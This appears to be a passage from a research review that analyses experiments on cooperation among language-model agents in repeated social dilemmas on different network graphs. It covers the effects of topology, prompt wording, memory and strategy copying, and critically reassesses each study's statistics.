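There was also no test in which all four neighbours kept cooperating for 25 rounds. According to the discussion section, models drifted towards random play even among cooperators, so some of the decline after the fifth round could have happened without defectors. Comparing the three tests at the same round avoids this problem, because only the number of defectors differs. Drift towards random play also cannot account for a fall to almost no cooperation with three defectors, because it would leave cooperation near 50 per cent.

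GPT-4 was therefore probably a conditional cooperator. Han and colleagues go too far when they conclude that language models do not adjust their cooperation to a changing social context.

### Why would a conditional cooperator not benefit from fixed neighbours?

Conditional cooperators benefit from fixed neighbours only if they can resume cooperating after an occasional defection. In the two-player games of Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected even once.

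Suppose eight agents on a ring with k = 2 all follow this unforgiving rule, and one of them defects once by mistake. In the next round, its two neighbours defect and never cooperate again. Five agents defect in the round after that, then seven, then all eight. With fixed neighbours, a single mistake can therefore end cooperation permanently.

This explains how cooperation could collapse on the ring, but not why it would be higher in a well-mixed population. If agents there remembered defections and reacted the same way, defection would spread about as fast, because each defector would keep meeting new agents.

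The difference may come from what the agents knew. Han and colleagues describe players in the well-mixed population as having no memory of past encounters. If they meant this literally, each round was like a first round, and a model that usually starts by cooperating would keep cooperating because it would never learn that anyone had defected. The higher cooperation in the well-mixed population would then come from the missing history, and the mixing itself might have no effect.

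The article's main text does not give the instructions for the well-mixed condition, so this question remains open. In the printed dialogue, agents are told they will have the same neighbours every round, so it cannot have been used unchanged in that condition. Rand and colleagues told people in their well-mixed groups that positions would be reshuffled.

A cleaner experiment would give agents in both conditions the previous round's moves and tell them truthfully whether their neighbours will change. If GPT-4 then cooperated equally often in both, the original difference probably came from the missing history.

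### Five runs and one way of asking

Five runs per condition are few, especially if a game tends either to stay cooperative or to collapse. Suppose all five well-mixed games stayed cooperative and two of the five ring games collapsed. A split this uneven would occur by chance 44 per cent of the time if the two conditions were the same. At least four of the five ring games would have to collapse for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Han and colleagues do not report a significance test comparing GPT-4's cooperation on the ring with its cooperation in the well-mixed population.

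More runs would not remove the influence of the prompt. Han and colleagues asked the models to pretend to be human because they wanted to know whether language models can stand in for people. Their experiment therefore measures how a model portrays a person, which may differ from how it would play without a role. The results are less informative about agents that act on their own behalf or for a user.

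Small changes to a role description can also have large effects. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same strategic persona written in different formats. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with a plain version and 23.0 per cent with a more descriptive one, averaged over 30 runs each. The largest difference between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

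Changing the plain version to the descriptive one had a smaller effect on GPT-5.2 when it played against scripted opponents, averaging 27 points. Two conditional cooperators can amplify a change in each other's behaviour. For example, suppose an agent cooperates 20 per cent of the time after its partner defects and 80 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates. Two such agents settle at 50 per cent cooperation. If a new wording raises both probabilities by 10 points, they settle at 75 per cent, although each would cooperate only 10 points more against a partner whose behaviour stayed the same. Ye and colleagues found amplification in three of the four models. In the fourth, DeepSeek, the effect was smaller between copies than against scripted opponents.

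In any comparison of fixed and changing neighbours, the prompts have to differ to describe each condition truthfully, so a difference in cooperation could come from the wording as well as from the neighbours. Researchers can check this by writing several versions of each prompt and testing whether the difference appears with all of them.

### What newer experiments add

Nobody appears to have repeated the ring experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest comparison is *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, in which five small open models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, played 100 rounds in pairs, with either a fixed partner or changing partners. The table shows cooperation rates for three of the models and for people in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs.

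| Players | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Phi | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100% | 100% |

Falcon cooperated more than 87 per cent of the time in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 cooperated somewhat more with changing partners. Phi showed the same reversal as GPT-4, and missing history could again explain it. Only agents with a fixed partner saw a record of the opponent's moves, so only they could retaliate, and retaliation can trap two agents in mutual defection.

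Each model played only one 100-round game per condition, so Phi's result could also reflect chance events in a single game. The prompt again asked the models to play a human, this time one with "limited ability to compute optimal strategies".

Tewolde and colleagues provide better evidence about recent models, because their agents had information about their partners whether they kept the same partner or changed partners. Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, even though each new partner came with a record of its past games. Games with the same partner continued after each round with a fixed probability, so the agents could not plan to defect in a known last round. The models gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for most of their decisions, and their reasoning included the point that cooperating could be the best choice for a selfish player.

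Keeping the same partner can therefore raise cooperation among recent models, at least in pairs. The benefit may be smaller on a ring, where an agent has to respond to all its neighbours with a single move.

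## Do language models cooperate more on some graph shapes than on others?

In a study by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, Llama 4 agents with fixed neighbours cooperated about as much on a lattice as on a heterogeneous network. Other studies have found differences between graph shapes, but their results differ on which shape produces the most cooperation, and most of them also changed something besides the shape. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the graph determined only whose past moves each agent could see.

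### Sixteen personalities on four graphs

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu placed 50 agents on four graphs for 20 rounds of the strict Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents in the revised version run on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. Each agent's prompt describes one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, from a popular questionnaire that sorts people partly by whether they decide by "thinking" or "feeling". The agent chooses a separate move for each neighbour. It sees the last five rounds with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type, and how much its neighbours overall cooperated in the last round.

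| Graph | Links on which both cooperated | Cooperative moves (estimated) | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 47.8% | 67% | 0.09 |
| Small-world, 10% of links rewired | 45.6% | 65% | 0.34 |
| Small-world, 50% of links rewired | 36.7% | 58% | 0.14 |
| Scale-free | 42.0% | 61% | 0.26 |

The first column of results is what Qiu calls the cooperation rate. It is lower than the share of individual moves that were cooperative, which most other studies report. That share can be estimated from the agents' earnings. Two cooperators earn 6 points between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 5, and two defectors earn 2. The average on the regular graph was 5.085 points per link. If both agents cooperated on 47.8 per cent of links, exactly one must have cooperated on about 39 per cent and neither on 13 per cent, so about 67 per cent of moves were cooperative. By this measure, the gap between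 the regular graph and the heavily rewired one is about 9 percentage points instead of 11.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

Qiu repeated the comparison with larger populations and with two more random seeds, which change the links and the placement of personalities. The table shows the share of links on which both agents cooperated.

| Graph | Seed 42 | Seed 100 | Seed 2026 | 100 agents | 300 agents |
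|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 47.8% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Small-world, 10% rewired | 45.6% | 62.7% | 51.0% | 52.6% | 49.8% |
| Small-world, 50% rewired | 36.7% | 58.1% | 47.8% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| Scale-free | 42.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 46.5% | 47.0% |

Cooperation was highest on the regular graph in every seed, followed by the lightly rewired one. But cooperation on the regular graph varied by 17 points between seeds, more than the largest gap between graphs within any seed (11 points). One likely reason for the variation between seeds is the mix of personalities, since feeling types cooperate much more than thinking types. If each of 50 agents has an even chance of being a feeling type, the share of feeling types has a standard deviation of 7 points.

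Comparing graphs within each seed removes much of this variation. Cooperation was higher on the regular graph than on the heavily rewired one by 11.1, 6.5 and 4.3 points. The average gap is 7.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to 16, so these three seeds alone do not rule out a difference of zero. In the larger populations, the gaps were 7.6 and 5.5 points. If the true gap is the same at every population size, the five runs can be pooled, which gives an average of 7.0 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 10.

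Qiu appears to have run the scale-free condition twice for every column of the table, because a separate experiment on hubs used it as a baseline. The two results differ by 0.5 to 3.7 points. A gap of 7 points exceeds this variation, so the graph probably made a difference in these simulations. The regular graph's lead of 1 to 5 points over the lightly rewired one is less certain.

The result does not carry over fully to other models. The scale-free graph usually produced the least cooperation with Llama, but it produced the most with Gemma 3, a small model from Google. With Gemma, both agents cooperated on 18.2 per cent of links in the scale-free graph, compared with 13 to 14 per cent in the other three. With a small Qwen 2.5 model, the regular and scale-free graphs tied at 6.3 per cent.

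### Clustering does not explain it

The regular graph has the lowest listed clustering of the four, although Qiu attributes its success to high clustering. Qiu argues that clustering lets groups of cooperators protect each other, while long-range shortcuts expose them to defectors. The first version of the paper describes the regular graph as a ring with four neighbours per agent, which would have a clustering of 0.5 and an average distance of about 6.6 steps between agents. The revised paper lists 0.09 and 3.0, which are close to the values for a random graph. Either the graph was not a ring or the listed properties are wrong.

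Variation in the number of neighbours per agent fits the results better. Every agent on the regular graph has four neighbours. Rewiring makes the numbers slightly unequal, more so at 50 per cent than at 10 per cent, and they are most unequal on the scale-free graph. In four of the five Llama runs, cooperation falls at each step as the numbers become more unequal. The way cooperation is measured may contribute to this pattern, because an average over links counts an agent with 12 neighbours six times as much as an agent with two.

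However, this explanation comes from looking at the results, and Gemma's results contradict it. A fair test would compare a ring with a random graph in which every agent also has four neighbours, so that only the clustering differs.

The incentives of the Prisoner's Dilemma do not seem to explain the order either. Qiu ran the Stag Hunt and the Snowdrift game on the same four graphs, and the regular graph again had the most cooperation in both. In two-player games, the agents cooperated 49 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 53 per cent in each of the other two, even though those two call for opposite replies to a cooperator. The type of game seems to have had little effect on the model's choices.

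### What did the agents respond to?

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Qiu removed them one at a time. Without the news about the neighbourhood, the share of links on which both agents cooperated fell from 37–48 per cent to 23–25 per cent. The estimated share of cooperative moves fell by a similar amount, from 58–67 per cent to 43–45 per cent.

The differences between the graphs also almost disappeared, as one would expect once every link is a separate game. The graph's effect therefore seems to depend on agents responding to their neighbourhood as a whole.

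The prompt's wording could make an agent's response to its neighbours' cooperation non-linear. The prompt gives the percentage of neighbours who cooperated, then adds a sentence such as "Most of your neighbors chose: DEFECT." That sentence changes when cooperation passes one half. Even a model that responds linearly to the percentage could therefore change its behaviour sharply at that point, and threshold responses let the graph's shape affect average cooperation. But Qiu removed the percentage, the majority sentence and the opening words "You are in a network" together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Keeping the percentage and deleting only the majority sentence would test the threshold explanation.

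Removing the record of earlier rounds barely changed average cooperation in two-player games (49.0 per cent with the record, 49.3 per cent without). Qiu concludes that personality drives the agents' behaviour more than reciprocity does. The averages alone do not prove this, because an agent that became more cooperative towards cooperators and equally less cooperative towards defectors could keep the same average. Qiu did not repeat the test on the graphs.

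When Qiu removed both players' personality types from the two-player game, cooperation fell to 7 per cent. Agents that defect this often would probably do so on any graph, so the reported topology effect may appear only when prompts give many agents a reason to cooperate.

### Who sits at the hubs

Qiu found a much larger effect by changing the personalities of the five best-connected agents on a scale-free graph of 50 agents. The other 45 had randomly assigned personalities.

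| The five best-connected agents | Seed 42 | Seed 100 | Seed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Consul" (warm, values harmony) | 67.5% | 70.4% | 54.8% |
| Random types | 43.8% | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| "Commander" (pursues success and efficiency) | 28.0% | 36.8% | 27.5% |

The average gap between the two kinds of hub is 33 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 18 to 49. The gap shrank to 23 points with 300 agents, which Qiu attributes to many of the other agents being farther from the hubs.

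Every condition uses the same kind of graph with different players, so this is not a topology effect in the sense used here. The experiment shows that some positions give an agent a lot of influence, but it does not show whether a scale-free graph leads to more or less cooperation than another graph.

Much of the fall in mutual cooperation with "Commander" hubs could occur even if the other agents didn't change their behaviour. On a graph of this kind, the five best-connected agents are typically part of about half of all links. If they never cooperated and the other agents played as before, the share of links with mutual cooperation would fall from 44 to 22 per cent. The actual share with the first seed was 28 per cent.

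The rise with "Consul" hubs is harder to explain in this way. If the hubs always cooperated, mutual cooperation on their links would match their neighbours' cooperation rate of about 60 per cent, which would raise the overall figure to about 52 per cent. The actual figure was 67.5 per cent, so other agents must have cooperated more too. They may have been responding to the hubs' moves or to the "Consul" label, since each agent sees its neighbour's personality type. In two-player games, agents without a personality cooperated more with feeling types.

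Qiu does not report a test with the same five "Consul" agents at poorly connected positions, which would separate the influence of the hubs from the effect of adding five cooperative agents.

### Graphs that the agents can change

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025) reports that random graphs "dramatically" improve cooperation. Eight agents played 16 rounds, each starting with one dollar. A cooperator pays 5 cents per neighbour and each neighbour receives 10 cents, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is 2. The table shows how often the agents cooperated when all eight ran on the same model and when each of the four models ran two of them.

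| Model | Small-world | Scale-free | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi-3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| All four mixed | 66% | 70% | 76% |

After each round, agents could drop a randomly selected neighbour or link to a randomly selected stranger, and they were prompted to base this decision on that player's last move. The labels in the table therefore describe only the starting graphs. Cooperation could also rise because agents avoided defectors, which they could not do on a fixed graph.

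The graphs also had very different numbers of links. In the mixed games, agents started with an average of 6.25 neighbours on the small-world graph, 3.5 on the scale-free graph and 2.5 on the random one. Each of the eight agents could have at most seven neighbours, so the small-world graph started with almost every possible link. By the end, the averages had risen to about 6.5, 5.75 and 5.

The number of neighbours affects how long an agent can afford to cooperate, because agents without enough money have to defect. An agent with six neighbours pays 30 cents a round to cooperate. If nobody else cooperates, it can afford three rounds, whereas an agent with two neighbours can afford ten. Gemma 3 cooperated most on the graph that started with the fewest links and least on the graph that started with the most. The number of neighbours, rather than the graph's shape, could easily explain this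 difference.

Fardnia and colleagues average over several runs but do not report how many runs they used or how much the results varied between them. Their results therefore cannot show whether a difference such as 40 versus 43 per cent for Phi-3 is more than chance.

deCurto and deZarza report a third order. Among 40 agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, small-world graphs led to more cooperation than scale-free or random ones. But their agents combine the language model's output with built-in evolutionary dynamics. Without those dynamics, cooperation levelled off at 55 per cent, compared with a peak of 80 per cent with them, so the order may come from the added rules and not from the model.

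### Changing only who sees whom

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. Ten agents, all running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, played a public goods game as one group for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent could contribute up to 20 units. The pool was multiplied by five and shared equally, so for each unit contributed, the contributor lost a net half unit and the group gained a net four. The graph determined only whose past contributions each agent could see.

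Ilami and Heydari compared four graphs with 40 one-way observation links each, so agents saw four others on average. They ran each condition 12 times. The contributions in the table are estimated from the group's earnings, so early rounds count somewhat more than late ones.

| Who sees whom | Clustering | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A few highly visible hubs | 0.60 | 61% |
| Everybody sees the same number | 0.50 | 60% |
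| Well-mixed links | 0.65 | 53% |
| Two tight groups joined by a bridge | 0.86 | 35% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, so the low contributions in the two-group graph are unlikely to be due to chance. An overall test of the four graphs gives a p-value of 0.0008. The two-group graph also has by far the highest clustering, so the result is the opposite of what we would expect if Qiu's explanation were right.

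Agents saw others' contributions but not their earnings, so they could not identify high earners to copy. When the agents that an agent observed had contributed ten units more on average, it contributed about 3.8 units more in the next round. Contributions by agents it did not observe made almost no difference.

Ilami and Heydari suggest that low contributions become entrenched within each group because the bridge brings in too little influence from outside. They illustrate the general idea with a linear model in which agents move part of the way towards the average contribution of those they observe. But that model cannot explain the result. In the model, the average contribution does not depend on the graph when every agent observes, and is observed by, the same number of others. The regular graph meets this condition exactly and the two-group graph almost exactly, yet their contributions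 differ by 25 points.

The agents must therefore have responded in a way the linear model does not capture. They may, for example, follow a low contributor more readily than a high one. Ilami and Heydari fitted only straight lines to the agents' responses, so their analysis cannot test this.

The number of agents each agent observed mattered even more than the shape. By the same estimate, average contributions were 66 per cent when agents saw only the group's total and 29 per cent when they also saw every other agent's contributions. Shape made little difference in two coordination games, where the group does best if its members agree.

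These results show that graph shape can change cooperation among language models that do not copy high earners. But the results come from one small model and a game in which agents cannot reward or punish particular neighbours. Nobody has tested whether the two-group graph also lowers cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma where agents play only with their neighbours.

### Telling agents about the network

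How the prompt describes a graph can also affect cooperation. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents, each running on a different model, played a Stag Hunt in which cooperation paid off only if all four cooperated. Before choosing, each agent sent a one-word message, and the graph determined who received it. The table shows how often all four cooperated.

| Who receives the messages | Prompt describes the restriction | Prompt does not mention it |
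|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours on a ring | 5% | 100% |
| Only the hub, whose message goes to everybody | 0% | 80% |

On the ring, agents received the same two messages whether or not the prompt mentioned the restriction, so the missing third message cannot explain the collapse in cooperation. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who know about the restriction worry about players whose messages they cannot see. But the prompts that did not mention the restriction also left out the number of players, and agents cooperated more under those prompts even when everybody received every message. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of knowing about the restriction.

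Prompt wording also had a larger effect than the graph in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), where groups of agents searched a grid for high payoffs. One sentence in the prompt about how to start the search changed the group's payoff by more than three times the largest difference between graphs.

Qiu uses the same prompt template on all four graphs, so different instructions cannot explain the gaps in cooperation between them. But the size of those gaps could depend on the template, as the ablation of the neighbourhood news suggests. Repeating the comparison with several templates would show how much of the effect comes from the graph and how much from the way the prompt describes the neighbours.

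## Does the graph matter once language-model agents copy one another's strategies?

In the experiments described so far, agents kept the same model and basic instructions for the whole game. They could respond to their neighbours, but successful strategies could not spread between agents. In theory, copying higher earners is the main reason a graph affects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the effect should return once language-model agents can copy each other. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. Its agents adopted strategies by pairwise imitation and reproduced cooperation dynamics known from mathematical models.

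A full test would compare two graphs with and without copying. If copying creates the topology effect, cooperation should differ between the graphs only when agents copy. The studies below cover parts of this comparison, and their results conflict on which graph helps cooperation.

### Prompts that replicate

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026), 50 GPT-4o agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on several graphs. Each agent's strategy is a prompt in English, French or Hindi, and the prompts replicate and mutate over 100 generations.

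An agent that inherits a prompt inherits a strategy, which may be conditional. Agents can therefore respond to each other within a game while strategies spread between generations. In a similar simulation, Cimini and Sánchez let moody players copy the parameters of higher earners, and cooperation then generally depended on the graph.

Cooperation among the GPT-4o agents persisted on every graph and in every language, and it was highest on scale-free graphs. It fluctuated widely on the complete graph and on the star, where one central agent is linked to all the others. Across languages, French populations were the most volatile, Hindi ones drifted towards defection, and English ones kept a balanced mix of strategies.

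The result for scale-free graphs agrees with the classical models in which players copy successful hubs. A hub can also make cooperation unstable, as the star graph shows. In a star of 50 agents, all 49 links include the central agent, so no pair can cooperate if it always defects. Changing that one agent's prompt so that it cooperates can raise mutual cooperation from 0 to 100 per cent.

On most graphs other than the complete graph and the star, more cooperative agents also had higher fitness. Clustering could explain this, because cooperators on a complete graph cannot surround themselves with other cooperators. But copying creates clusters of cooperators only if prompts are copied to nearby positions. If a successful prompt can appear anywhere in the population, the graph still affects which agents earn the most, but it does not group similar strategies together.

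### A copying rule with a language model as adviser

The evolutionary rules that de Curtò and de Zarzà added to a language model in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (2026) also include copying, but in their study the scale-free graph came last. The agents played 50 rounds of the strict Prisoner's Dilemma on a small-world, a scale-free and a random graph. Each agent has a propensity p, its basic probability of cooperating. After every round, a formula updates it:

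new p = (1 − g)p + g(0.40N + 0.35R + 0.25A).

The learning rate g averages 0.15, so p moves about 15 per cent of the way towards a weighted average of three targets.

The copying target is N = Fm + (1 − F)p, where m is the neighbours' average propensity. F is the Fermi probability with K = 0.5, calculated from Δ, the neighbours' average earnings minus the agent's own. Earnings are summed over all links, so Δ is often several points, which puts F close to 0 or 1.

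The reinforcement target is R = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8(r − 2))), where r is the agent's payoff per neighbour. R rises with r whether the agent cooperated or defected.

The advice target is A = p + tc(a − p), where a is 1 if the language model recommends cooperation and 0 if it recommends defection. The model's stated confidence in that advice is c, and the agent's trust in it is t, which averages 0.35. Agents also use this formula to choose their moves, cooperating with probability A. In the main runs, Llama 3.3 70B proposes a move and criticises it in a second call, and a fixed rule combines the two replies.

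Suppose an agent with p = 60 per cent cooperated, as did two of its three neighbours. It earned 6 points, or 2 per neighbour, so R is 50 per cent. One neighbour is a hub that earned 30 and has a propensity of 90 per cent. The other two earned 3 and 6, with propensities of 40 and 20 per cent. The neighbours earned 13 on average, so F is almost 1, and N equals their average propensity, 50 per cent. If the model recommends cooperation with a confidence of 0.7, A is about 70 per cent. The weighted average of the three targets is 55 per cent, so p falls to 59.2 per cent.

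In the classical models, this agent would probably copy the hub if it compared itself with that neighbour. Here the hub's high earnings make the agent copy the average of all its neighbours, including two who earned little. This rule is closer to conformity than to copying success, and it gives a successful cooperating hub much less influence. This may be one reason the scale-free graph did not help.

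The reinforcement part is also unusual. The table shows its target for four outcomes.

| Agent's move | Neighbours' moves | Payoff per neighbour | Target for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | All defected | 0 | 17% |
| Defected | All defected | 1 | 31% |
| Cooperated | All cooperated | 3 | 69% |
| Defected | All cooperated | 5 | 92% |

The formula pushes an agent that exploits cooperative neighbours towards cooperation more strongly than one that cooperates with them. It in effect makes agents conditional cooperators, because an agent's payoff rises when its neighbours cooperate, whatever its own move. In the reinforcement-learning model of Ezaki and colleagues, by contrast, successful defectors become more likely to defect.

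### Three graphs and one shock

At round 30, de Curtò and de Zarzà set the propensity of six randomly chosen agents to zero. The table shows cooperation in the five rounds before this shock and in the last ten rounds. The average number of neighbours follows from how they built each graph, and for the random graph it is an expected value.

| Graph | Average neighbours | Before the shock | At the end |
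|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 6 | 68% | 59.5% |
| Random | 4.7 | 68% | 54.8% |
| Scale-free | 5.6 | 68.5% | 46.0% |

The choice of graph made almost no difference before the shock, even though the agents had been copying each other for 30 rounds. If copying makes the graph matter in this system, the effect appears only after a disturbance.

The later differences come from one run per graph. De Curtò and de Zarzà repeated the small-world condition with ten random seeds, and their confidence interval implies that final cooperation has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points across seeds. The difference between two independent runs would then have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The 5-point gap between the small-world and random graphs is well within that range, and even the 13.5-point gap between the small-world and scale-free graphs could be chance. All three runs started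 with the same agents, which may have removed some of the variation.

Chance matters especially on the scale-free graph, because the damage depends on which agents the shock hits. If it hits six of 40 agents at random, there is a 58 per cent chance that it hits at least one of the five best-connected agents. Repeating the run with different targets would show whether the graph is fragile in general or only when a hub defects.

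The prompts also differed between graphs. They included the network topology and the agent's number of neighbours, and this description alone could have changed the model's advice.

### Did copying raise cooperation?

De Curtò and de Zarzà also ran a version in which only the language model's advice changed the agents' propensities. Over ten seeds on the small-world graph, final cooperation averaged 59.6 per cent in this version and 60.8 per cent in the full one, not a significant difference. Cooperation peaked higher in the full version and kept fluctuating, whereas the advice-only agents soon settled into always cooperating or always defecting.

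This comparison removed both reinforcement and copying, so it cannot separate their effects. It also used only the small-world graph. A topology effect caused by copying would disappear without copying, but testing that requires running the advice-only version on the scale-free graph too.

When agents on the small-world graph followed only Fermi imitation, cooperation ended at just 11.3 per cent. This agrees with the classical theory, since the equivalent of b/c for these payoffs is about 2.33, far below the average of six neighbours per agent.

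A rough calculation suggests that cooperation in the full system depends mainly on the advice. The calculation assumes a well-mixed population, leaves out copying, and uses the average trust of 0.35 and a confidence of 0.7. Under reinforcement and advice together, the population reaches about 76 per cent cooperation if the model always recommends cooperation and about 30 per cent if it always recommends defection.

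In simulations on the small-world graph without a shock, cooperation ended at 69 to 78 per cent when the average starting propensity to cooperate was 40 per cent or more, and at 35 to 40 per cent when it was 25 per cent or less. With the usual shock, the choice of language model mattered about twice as much as the choice of graph. Llama 3.3 70B ended at 60 per cent cooperation and Hermes 4 70B at 57 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B ended at 34 per cent.

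Two stable levels could also explain why the graphs diverged only after the shock. Cooperation fell to a low of 35 per cent on the scale-free graph, compared with 45 per cent on the small-world graph. If cooperation falls far enough, it may stay near the lower level, even if it would have recovered from a slightly smaller drop. The graph would then matter because the agents' response has a threshold, as in the Stag Hunt simulations of Roca and colleagues, and its effect would not require copying.

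### Copying without a graph

Willis and colleagues show more clearly what copying alone does to strategies written by language models. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that runs on one of three models and has either a Collective or a Selfish attitude. In each generation, the assistants play in random groups of 4 or 64 until each has played four games. Each user then picks a random peer and copies that peer's model and attitude with a Fermi probability.

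Earnings are rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the chance of copying ranges only from 27 to 73 per cent. A user who changes model or attitude receives a new strategy from the matching set of programs. Random changes to model or attitude keep some variety in the population.

Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size. Besides the public goods game, they used a collective-risk game, in which everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes, and a common-pool game, in which players harvest a resource that regrows. Welfare in the table runs from 0 per cent for the lowest possible total earnings to 100 per cent for the highest.

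| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

If earnings did not influence copying, half the users would be Collective on average. Compared with that baseline, copying reduced the Collective share in every case except the common-pool game with groups of four. Small groups slowed the spread of selfish strategies more than they encouraged cooperative ones.

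Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection protects Collective users in small groups. Some groups of four consist entirely of Collective assistants and do very well, which hardly ever happens in groups of 64. If these lucky groupings were the main reason, the effect should weaken when each assistant plays more games and its luck averages out. But raising the number of games from 4 to 16 left the Collective share in the public goods game at 40 per cent.

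The incentives offer a simpler explanation, at least for the public goods game. Each contribution is doubled and divided equally among the group, so a player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. The net loss from contributing is almost twice as large in the larger group. The incentive to defect therefore grows with group size, unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma where b/c stays the same as players gain neighbours.

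Users in this model copy peers from the whole population, and groups form at random. Assistants with similar strategies are therefore no more likely to meet each other than to meet any others, which rules out network reciprocity. Placing the same strategies on a graph and letting users copy only their neighbours would show whether local copying protects cooperation, with this simulation as the well-mixed baseline.

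### A graph effect without copying

The graph can matter a great deal for agents that never copy one another, if they keep learning. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained populations of 32 agents, each using a small neural network rather than a language model to learn from its own payoffs. Each agent played one randomly chosen neighbour at a time and saw only that neighbour's previous move. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost.

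Agents trained for 100,000 rounds on each of 300 graphs: 100 random, 100 small-world and 100 scale-free. On most random graphs with more than a fifth of all possible links, the agents all ended up defecting. Defection was also more common on scale-free graphs with more links.

Son and colleagues attribute the effect of extra links to how stable an agent's opponents are. An agent that repeatedly meets tit-for-tat players learns that defecting now loses it cooperation later. With their payoffs and a discount factor of 0.99, always cooperating against tit-for-tat is worth 20 points, and always defecting is worth −19.5. At a discount factor of 0.2, both are worth the same. An agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy several times in a row, and they argue that this has a similar effect to caring less about the future.

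The small-world graphs provide a better test of whether the graph's shape matters, because the average number of neighbours was always four. Mutual defection tended to rise as Son and colleagues rewired more links. It stayed below 60 per cent when the average distance between agents was more than 3.5 steps, and exceeded 90 per cent on some graphs with distances below 3. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster when agents are closer together, because each agent that learns to defect changes what its neighbours learn. But rewiring also reduces clustering and makes the number of neighbours vary more from agent to agent, so distance may not be the cause.

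Processes other than copying can therefore also make graph shape matter. These agents change their response functions as they play, whereas the language models in the earlier graph experiments had fixed parameters and could adapt only to the information in their prompts. A language model that kept training on its own results might behave more like these learners.

### When would anyone copy a deployed agent?

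In practice, copying may happen between the people who use agents. Willis and colleagues describe their simulation as a model of how users select agents. A user can tell a friend which assistant they use, what general instructions they gave it, and how satisfied they are with it. The assistant's exact strategy is harder to pass on because the user usually does not know it.

They give the example of many assistants that share an online service with limited capacity. An assistant that sends more requests gets more done for its user but slows the service for everyone else. The assistants make too many decisions for users to approve each one, so users choose a general policy and may switch if another user's works better.

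The model leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs, and any other reason for choosing an assistant besides its results. Willis and colleagues therefore present the outcomes as a sign of where copying would lead. They don't predict how quickly it would happen or whether a particular market would get there.

User-level copying also involves two networks, one linking the assistants that interact and the other linking the users who exchange advice. The classical models use the same graph for both, so players who copy a cooperator's strategy also interact with that cooperator. If users copy friends whose assistants never interact with their own, cooperative strategies can spread without forming clusters in the assistants' network, which would then give cooperators little protection from defectors.
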